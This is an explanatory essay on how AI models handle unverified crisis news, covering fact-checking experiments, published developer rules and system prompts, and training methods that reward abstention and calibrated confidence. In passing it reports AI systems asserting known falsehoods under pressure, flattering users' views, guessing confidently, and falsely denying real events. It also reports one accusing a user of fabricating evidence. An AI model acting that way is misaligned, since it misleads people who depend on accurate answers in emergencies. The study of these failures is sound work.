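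The harm may be brief or partly artificial. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had gone. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that general scepticism may be a product of study design, such as showing participants more false items than true ones. Still, even a few days of misplaced doubt can be dangerous in a crisis. The flat denial about the chemical plant ended with a general warning that misinformation often spreads after accidents. That warning gives the resident no information about the post, and it could make her doubt a real evacuation order an hour later.

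### What confirmation adds

Wack and Warren cite an experiment on claims about the Olympics in which confirming accurate content strengthened belief in it. They also cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with corrections worded as confirmations than as refutations. An assistant can often choose either wording. For example, "It's true that the company is still testing the water" and "It's false that tests have found contamination" could both follow from the same company statement.

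Confirming true claims also helps readers interpret claims that have no label. In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines led readers to rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate, apparently because they assumed those had been checked. The same effect appeared among 1,568 people deciding which headlines to share. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval.

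Those experiments used separate headlines, but readers could respond the same way to the claims within a single post. If the assistant rejects the claim about the water and doesn't mention the smoke, the resident may assume it checked the claim about the smoke and found it true. If it rejects the claims about the water and the cover-up without confirming the explosion, she may doubt the whole post. Saying what is known about each claim guards against both mistakes.

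However, confirmation can make readers too confident. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) includes a conversation with a participant who was 60% confident that a true story about elections in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the AI supplied background on the country's politics and election procedures, the participant was 100% confident that the story was real. The participant was right, but similar background would also make a false story about the same election sound plausible. An assistant that explains how chemical fires produce toxic smoke could similarly convince the resident that this smoke is toxic. Wack and Warren ask whether notes that confirm posts on X would also encourage confidence in content that misleads in context.

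### When an AI does the checking

The best-known warning about AI fact-checks is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some saw fact-checks by people, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's.

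ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, wrongly rejected four and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Fact-checks by people raised it by 18 points (d = 0.50). Almost all of that gain came from belief in true headlines, which rose by nearly 16 points. ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines that it could hardly have matched this rise.

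When ChatGPT wrongly rejected four true headlines, belief in them fell by about 13 points. Among participants who could choose whether to see its fact-checks, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that it had correctly rejected. The fact-checks may not have caused this difference, since the people who looked may already have been more inclined to believe the headlines. Still, results from people who had to read a fact-check may not apply to people who asked for one.

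*@Grok Is This True?* reports much more encouraging results from a later survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which was preregistered (the researchers published their plan in advance). Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

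The results conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT 3.5 was an early model that often had no information about the event in the headline, while Grok and Perplexity can search the web. People appear to follow an AI's verdict in both cases, so the effect depends largely on how often the AI is right.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) supports this reading with a newer model. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT 5.1, searched the web, and had to open with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One chatbot used left-leaning news sources and the other used right-leaning ones. The table gives the average change in trust in each experiment.

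| Chatbot's verdict | Headline was true | Headline was false |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 and −1.02 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

Wrongly rejecting a true headline shifted people's ratings about as much as correctly confirming one. In the first experiment, the gains and losses on true headlines would cancel out if the chatbot confirmed 51% of them and rejected 49%. These chatbots did far better, labelling 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, partly because their instructions told them to consult fact-checking sites when possible. ChatGPT 3.5 had fallen below 51%, with three confirmations against four rejections. The calculation is rough because the headlines that a chatbot gets wrong may be unusual. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking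 again.

The chatbots' politics made little difference. People updated their trust even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant, though such a chatbot was somewhat less persuasive when it confirmed true headlines they didn't welcome. That seems at odds with the partisan response to Grok. The difference may be that Grok has a public reputation, while participants had never encountered these chatbots before.

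### How readers take a hedge

Communicators often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure with a numerical range, and others saw one with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

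This finding is a good reason to give a range when one exists. "Between 150 and 168 deaths, according to different reports" should reduce trust in an assistant less than "the exact toll is uncertain", and is more informative. It is less useful for the tap water, where no published range exists.

Readers can benefit from trusting a language model somewhat less. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from an invented AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that people did better because they copied fewer of its wrong answers, though they still copied some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. So "I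 can't find a test result" may be a better warning than "the situation remains unclear".

In that experiment, the hedge came with an answer. When a hedge replaces the verdict, its effect is less predictable. When DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's unsure replies to two false headlines, belief in those headlines rose by 9 points. The replies often said that something was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. Readers may have heard the first half as a partial admission, much as Swanson heard the US Steel spokesperson's "Possibly, quite possibly". In two experiments with chatbots that He and colleagues built, the verdict "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines both times. It lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other.

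Saying "I can't verify this" can influence whether readers believe a claim, and a developer can't assume that it affects every reader the same way. Wording probably explains part of the difference, since "It is possible that" encourages belief and the label "Unverifiable" encourages doubt. The small number of hedged headlines could also explain some of it. An assistant can leave less to interpretation by stating what it looked for, what it found, and what any missing evidence means.

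### Conversations about events still unfolding

Most of these experiments used claims already known to be true or false. Researchers needed known answers to score the headlines, and the medical questions also had correct answers. Participants also had little at stake. Someone who smells smoke may read less carefully than a paid participant, or be much more willing to accept a precaution. Two experiments that took place within days of an attack are therefore worth examining closely.

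*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. A follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts*, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect survived most of the changes. It appeared to depend mainly on the facts and evidence that the AI provided.

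In the first days after an attack, there are few facts to provide. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether the method would still work. Their first experiment began three days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event. The second began six days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042. Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then discussed it with a version of Gemini instructed to talk them out of it. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

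Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 7.0 points after the attack on Trump and 7.5 points after the killing of Kirk (d just under 0.4 in both cases). Believers' average scores on the conspiracy questions were around 64, so the reduction was roughly a tenth, about half the proportional effect in the 2024 experiment. The conversation also lowered confidence by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. These differences imply that the list alone lowered confidence by only about a point. A general bulletin about an event may therefore do little to reduce someone's specific suspicion about it.

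Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini relied less on evidence than GPT-4 had in conversations about older theories, and more on the need for caution when information is missing. In one reply, it distinguished between a lack of full transparency and a deliberate cover-up. The resident needs this distinction because the plant post treats official silence as proof. But the researchers did not vary the arguments at random, so their results don't show whether this one persuaded people.

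After the attack on Trump, the conversation reduced belief in a cover-up but did not increase trust in the official explanation, which hardly existed yet. After Kirk was killed, there was an official account, and trust in it rose by 5 points. An assistant can apparently weaken an unsupported suspicion without asking people to trust the authorities, so the method should be useful when officials are a party to the dispute.

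The evidence for wider effects is mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant overall effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

These conversations were also much longer than a typical exchange with an assistant, with at least five rounds each and an average length of about seven minutes. More importantly, the model had instructions to argue for one side. Costello and colleagues hope such a conversation would fail when the conspiracy is real, at least if relevant evidence is available. On the first day after the Uvalde shooting, there was little evidence available that the police had held back, so a persuasive assistant with the same instructions might have talked people out of a true belief. Costello and colleagues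 also cite preliminary research in which language models were as good at increasing conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them. An assistant answering questions during a crisis should therefore set out the evidence on each part of a claim, without trying to steer the user toward a particular belief.

In the experiment on Kirk's killing, the model made an error like ChatGPT's about Maduro. In 34 conversations, it generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. About half of the 1,982 participants discussed the killing with the model, so the error occurred in roughly 3% of those conversations. Excluding the 34 conversations did not materially change the immediate results.

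People follow an AI's wrong verdicts, and the continued influence effect suggests that some of the false belief remains even after they learn of the correction.

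## What developers' published rules ask for

Readers tend to follow an assistant's verdict even when it is wrong, so it matters what developers want an assistant to do when it doesn't know the answer. Some developers publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Anthropic and xAI also publish system prompts, the instructions an app gives a model at the start of every conversation.

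These documents describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what users get. When OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, similarly warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false. Checking whether the rules allowed a bad answer can still show whether the developer needs better rules or a model that follows the existing ones.

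### Events after the cutoff

Anthropic's system prompt *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, puts the model's knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. Under the prompt, Claude should answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone today. If Claude can't verify a claim about a later event without searching, it "neither confirms nor denies" the claim and suggests a web search.

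A model that followed this rule would not have said that Maduro's capture "didn't happen", as ChatGPT did. If the resident near the chemical plant asked Claude Opus 5 about the post with search turned off, an answer within the rule could be:

> I can't tell you whether this happened, because my information ends in May 2026 and I can't search the web in this chat. If you turn on web search, I can look for statements from the fire service and the water company. Until you know more, it's sensible to drink bottled water and keep the windows closed. The post gives no real evidence of a cover-up, since officials may not have any test results to report yet.

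The assistant expresses equal doubt about the explosion and the water. That would be a fault if it had searched, but it has no information about either. Its comment on the cover-up is allowed because assessing the post's argument doesn't require a search. The advice about water and windows makes the answer useful, but the rule on the cutoff doesn't require it, so an assistant could comply by giving only the answer's first two sentences.

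The two parts of Anthropic's rule can conflict. An informed person from a few months earlier would find it plausible that a burning chemical plant gives off harmful smoke, and could reasonably say so. The same person would have wrongly thought it very unlikely that US forces would capture the Venezuelan president. The instruction to neither confirm nor deny therefore has to take priority over the model's estimate of what is plausible, especially when the news is extraordinary.

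Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, goes further by instructing Claude to flag any specific figure, name or fact it can't verify when stating it, and to say it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one. This limits the doubt to a particular detail, such as a death toll, and keeps the rest of the answer clear. The rule would also have covered Gemini's mistake of presenting an inferred time as a fact about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The November prompt for Opus 5 has only a more general instruction for the model to say when it isn't certain of something it recalls.

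### What OpenAI's values imply

The October version of the Model Spec groups OpenAI's guidance under five values, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The table below lists them, with definitions from Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| Value | Part of OpenAI's definition | What it implies for the resident's question |
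|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | She asked whether the post is true, but she also needs to know whether to drink the water |
| Harm minimization | Account for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions | "There is no evidence of contamination" needs the addition that nobody has published a test |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Confirm the explosion and admit that the safety of the water is unknown |
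| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Tell her which evidence would settle the matter, and that bottled water is a cheap precaution |
| Care | Attend to the circumstances of those affected | Mention that a household with a baby has more reason to be careful |

The row on harm covers answers that mislead with true statements, since false reassurance is a foreseeable consequence of them.

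All five values favour something close to the part-by-part answer and count against the flat denial, but they are too general to settle every detail. A model focused on preventing harm might warn her in alarming terms not to touch the water, while one focused on honesty would stress that there is no sign of contamination. Worked examples could show how to balance the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, and criticises many of its new examples because their answers are overdetermined and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The plant post is a difficult case because its four claims need different answers.

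OpenAI had also revised its guidance on premises in the Spec's previous update, on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, that update clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The word "unsupported" is important in a crisis because many premises are neither proved nor disproved. If a rule covered only false premises, a model asked "Why are officials hiding the contamination?" might either accept the contamination or deny it. It would do better to reply that no evidence of contamination has appeared so far and that the tests aren't finished.

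### Short answers and stated uncertainty

Developers also want answers to be short. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should keep "disclaimers and caveats" brief and devote most of a response to the main answer. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors. But its March 2026 release notes present fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" as an improvement in GPT-5.3 Instant. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it also made GPT-6's chat responses more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*).

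In the plant case, an answer can be brief and still open about uncertainty if it includes the lack of a water test in the main answer and leaves out blanket hedges. A rule could tell the model to cut any caveat that would apply equally well to a different event. Without such a rule, a model might shorten its answer by dropping the sentence about the missing test.

Instructions from a company that builds on a model could also stop the model from expressing uncertainty. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users and developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of the February 2025 version, shows that "Do not lie" then ranked above "Express uncertainty". Another company could build a fact-checking app on an OpenAI model and instruct the model to reply only "true" or "false". If the current Spec still treats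 expressing uncertainty as a weaker default, the model might comply and label the plant post "false", which would deny the explosion as well as the cover-up.

Anthropic lets Claude decline when a user asks for a one-word answer on a complex or contested issue. Claude can instead give a nuanced answer and explain why a short one wouldn't be appropriate. With partly true claims, it would seldom need to refuse a short answer outright, because "only partly" is nearly as short as "yes" or "no".

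Another of Anthropic's style rules is harder to reconcile with a part-by-part answer. Claude should generally not "quote or paraphrase parts of the user's messages" unless asked, because it can seem rude. But Claude has to restate the claims in the resident's post to answer her. She arguably asked for that by asking whether the post is true, but a model that applied the rule strictly might reply that "the first part is accurate but the rest isn't", and she could mistake which claims it meant.

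### Politicians and official sources

Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should state settled facts and broad consensus plainly on contested subjects, and add no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested". This rule suits a debate about whether weak regulation led to the explosion, but it is harder to apply when governments dispute a fact. A few days after the Minab strike, Iran, Israel and the United States disagreed about who was responsible, while satellite images already made an air attack look more likely than a single misfired missile. Claude could follow the rule by reporting that evidence without naming a culprit, but it could also follow it by listing what each government said and leaving out the images.

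The instructions on politicians leave a similar gap. If someone asks for information about a politician, Claude should describe what the politician has said and done, favourable or not, but not "volunteer arguments for or against them". On the day after the Uvalde shooting, a user might have asked what the governor thought of the police response. Reporting only his praise would have been accurate, but the user might have concluded that the police had acted bravely. Adding that no independent investigator had confirmed his account would not have been an argument against him, so the rule seems to allow this context, but it doesn't require it.

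The prompt doesn't explain how to weigh official statements about breaking news against other evidence. It does rank sources for another subject where mistakes are dangerous, children's doses of non-prescription medicine. If search is available, Claude should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory.

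A developer could write a comparable rule for emergencies. The assistant would look for notices from the water company and the emergency services. If it found none, it would say so, give the time of its search, and avoid calling the water safe or unsafe. A medicine's label exists before any parent asks about it, but water test results may take two days, so the rule would also need to cover what the assistant can usefully say in the meantime. It would also need to include another source for the assistant to consult when the authority is itself accused of wrongdoing.

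### Rules that outsiders can't read

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published Claude prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off, and the company doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Outsiders therefore can't read the instructions about when to search and which results to trust, which matter most in a crisis.

*claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, uploaded anonymously to Diffchecker, appears to contain one of these unpublished prompts, though nothing establishes that the text is genuine. It includes an instruction to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident Claude is. Such a rule would be sensible because it would trigger a search for "Is the tap water in this town safe to drink?" even if the resident forgot to mention the explosion.

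In November 2025, OpenAI and Google did not publish system prompts for their most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The Reuters Institute found that Google withholds AI summaries for certain searches on breaking stories. This shows some of Google's approach to developing news, but working out the underlying rule by watching which searches get a summary is slow.

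xAI publishes Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, though the published text has not always been complete. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. He attributed such gaps to the company updating the collection by hand.

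### Changes after failures

OpenAI's clarification about unsupported premises came seven months after ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its notes, so it is unclear whether the two are connected.

xAI did explain one of its changes. In July 2025 it found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought about a subject, it searched for the opinions of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI revised the prompt, and Willison highlights a new line requiring that responses "stem from your independent analysis". Neither failure involved crisis news, but Grok made a related mistake with the fake videos from Tel Aviv, when it let loosely related search results decide its answer. The new line would be only a partial remedy there, because a model has to rely on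 other people's evidence about an event that happened this afternoon.

Anthropic sometimes tells Claude about particular events after its training cutoff. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that the company suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Both dates fall after the model's cutoff. Under the notice, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison (2026) reads the notice as a guard against wrong answers, although Anthropic doesn't attribute it to any past failure. An earlier prompt had a similar clarification about Donald Trump's presidency, which Anthropic removed in April 2026, when a newer model's training data covered the subject, according to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

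These notices are reliable because a person has already established the facts, but each one covers a single event, and somebody has to decide the event is worth including. An explosion at a small town's chemical plant is unlikely to get one by six in the evening, so the resident has to depend on the general rules and on whether the assistant searches.

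## Training a model to answer this way

Developers get models to follow published rules mainly through training. Once a model has learned to predict text, they refine it, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the kinds of answer that score well become more likely. If the grader scores a flat denial about the chemical plant above an answer that assesses each part of the claim, the model will learn to write flat denials.

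### How ordinary training goes wrong

Most graders mark an answer either right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model graded this way should always guess, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave even partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that finds nothing about the town's water still scores better by guessing.

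Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, observed the effect during training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and "I don't know" soon almost disappeared from its answers. Their training method, GRPO, compares the scores of several answers to the same question, so if an honest "I don't know" and an invented fact both score −1, training doesn't favour the honest answer.

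Human ratings cause other problems. Many developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. It also warns that raters under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some kinds of sycophancy can grow stronger after this training, though most of the evidence is observational. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Someone rating answers about the plant can't test the water, so a confident answer may look better than an admission that nobody knows.

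Training data can also make real news look like a hoax. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 without web search. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* reports that the model denied it was 2025 and claimed he had used AI to fabricate the news articles he showed it. Its training data went only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it accepted the date once it could go online. Any description of 2025 events in that data had to be a forecast, fiction or a fake, so it is understandable that the model treated real articles as fabricated.

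A model may also judge a claim by what it resembles. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 false claims about eight events after its cutoff and asked for the basis of each verdict. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics, the model reported no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims, compared with only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, a long-standing subject of conspiracy theories. The other possible answers included a match with a known conspiracy template. Rejecting a claim on that basis always gave the correct verdict here because every claim was false, but it would give the wrong one for a true event that sounds like a conspiracy theory, such as US forces seizing a foreign president.

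### Making "I don't know" better than a guess

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring scheme built around a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives 3.)

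The threshold should depend on the harm a wrong answer would cause. With the invented numbers for the resident, the assistant should call the water safe only if it is more than 99% likely to be clean. The matching penalty is 99. A threshold of 0.75 would train the assistant to call the water safe at hour 6, when the probability was only about 97%.

An experiment in the 2026 paper shows how scoring affects which safeguards a developer keeps. The researchers put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary grading, so a developer aiming for high accuracy would drop it. When grading subtracted 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

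The researchers also tried stating the penalty in the question. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

Training can change this behaviour more directly. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with t = 0.5. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions when given retrieved documents.

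| Method | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Training with a right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL gave up some correct answers but made less than half as many errors as either alternative. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut errors without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. However, the reinforcement learning experiments in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) were inconclusive, and a separate method for deciding which answers to show did badly when calibrated on a different set of questions.

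A fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches only one level of caution, but an assistant needs more caution about drinking water than about the plant's opening date. In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user stated, the model behaved almost the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to a step in GRPO that rescales the scores within each group of answers. If half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know", the rescaled scores are −1 and +1 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the model gets almost no information about the size of the penalty.

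The researchers removed the rescaling and gradually reduced the largest penalties to keep training stable. When they raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, their version of Qwen3-4B increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

That is still short of 90%, and the method did worst on obscure facts. On one set of such questions, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy still fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the target. A question about one town's water is more like these than like the maths problems on which the method did well.

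### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to train a model to state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared gap between that score and the model's stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |
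| 30% | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 | 0 − 0.3² = −0.09 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage correct answers, since a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

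Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model therefore had to detect missing evidence, much as an assistant must when it finds the fire service's statement but no water test. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with the calibration reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively).

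On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the calibration reward and 0.46 without it. This is a large improvement, but questions about a new crisis are always unfamiliar too, and an error of about 20 percentage points is too big for decisions about drinking water.

The model also gave only one confidence level per answer. For the plant post, it would need to give one for each of the four claims, and the grader would have to score them separately. The resident doesn't need to see the numbers, but a developer could use them to check that the model writes "confirmed" only when its confidence is high.

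### Searching and using what it finds

Confidence should also determine whether an assistant searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it searched. Its instructions limited searches to current information or obscure facts, which may have made it search less.

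Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored search decisions on a scale from −1 to 1. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On questions without a cue, the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok fell from around 0.84 to below 0.6. This supports the suspicion that a model is less likely to search when a question about the tap water doesn't mention today's explosion.

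Training can also easily make a model search too much. *SAAS* (2026) shows that if the reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns to search for almost every question, because searching often helps and is never penalized. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search did not reliably solve the problem. *AdaSearch* (2025) trains the search decision in a separate stage and makes 34% to 38% fewer unnecessary searches than an earlier method. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes another method, IKEA, which trains on a mix of questions the model can answer from memory and questions it can't.

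These methods are mostly designed to reduce the number of searches. During a crisis, an unnecessary search delays the answer by a few seconds, but skipping a necessary one can lead an assistant to deny that a president has been captured. A developer should therefore penalise missed searches much more heavily for questions about recent events, or about places and people that may be in the news.

A model also has to accept what it finds, but training can make it accept too much. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept facts supplied in a marked part of the prompt. The researchers then supplied 50 clearly false claims that the original model had rejected. The model's rate of belief in them rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after training on 4,000. Such training might have helped ChatGPT accept reports of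 Maduro's capture, but it could also make a model accept the fake police statement about Sunil Tripathi. Training cases therefore need to include unreliable documents, so that a model can't succeed by accepting everything.

Training a model to handle conflicting documents requires a more detailed reward than TruthRL's. TruthRL scores an answer as correct, wrong or uncertain, so it doesn't reward a model for explaining that two agencies disagree. Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini answered much better when it was given the reason its sources conflicted. A developer could therefore reward the model for identifying the type of conflict as well as for its final answer. This reward would treat an outdated death toll differently from a dispute over who fired a missile.

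### Correcting false premises without rejecting true ones

Training a model to challenge users' false assumptions can make it challenge correct ones too. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods based on prompts, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and step-by-step fact-checking. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false assumptions also wrongly corrected more true ones.

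The researchers traced the problem to fact-checking. With web search on, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false premises in a set of cancer questions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database, it rejected 94% of the false premises and accepted 76% of the true ones.

False premises are also less common in real use than in most tests. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found them in about 13% of 100 real chatbot questions. If 13% of premises were false, a checker that accepted every premise would be right 87% of the time. A checker that performed as Gemini did would be right about 79% of the time based on its results for the Wikidata questions, and 39% based on its results for the cancer questions. The calculation shows how much excessive correction can lower accuracy, but accepting every premise would still be a bad policy in a crisis, where false premises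 may be more common and more dangerous.

The checkers tended to reject premises they could not prove, which is the same mistake as treating official silence as proof that a claim is false. Training data should therefore label premises as true, false or unsupported.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains models to stop and ask when a question lacks necessary information, and reports a similar trade-off. One setting raised detection of missing premises from 89% to 94% but lowered the overall success rate from 66% to 62%.

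### Building cases from past crises

These studies mostly use trivia, maths and encyclopedia questions. Cases based on past crises would be closer to what an assistant faces, and a proposal for building them follows. The nearest existing method, from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), trains models with critiques that judge each claim by what people could reasonably have known on a set date.

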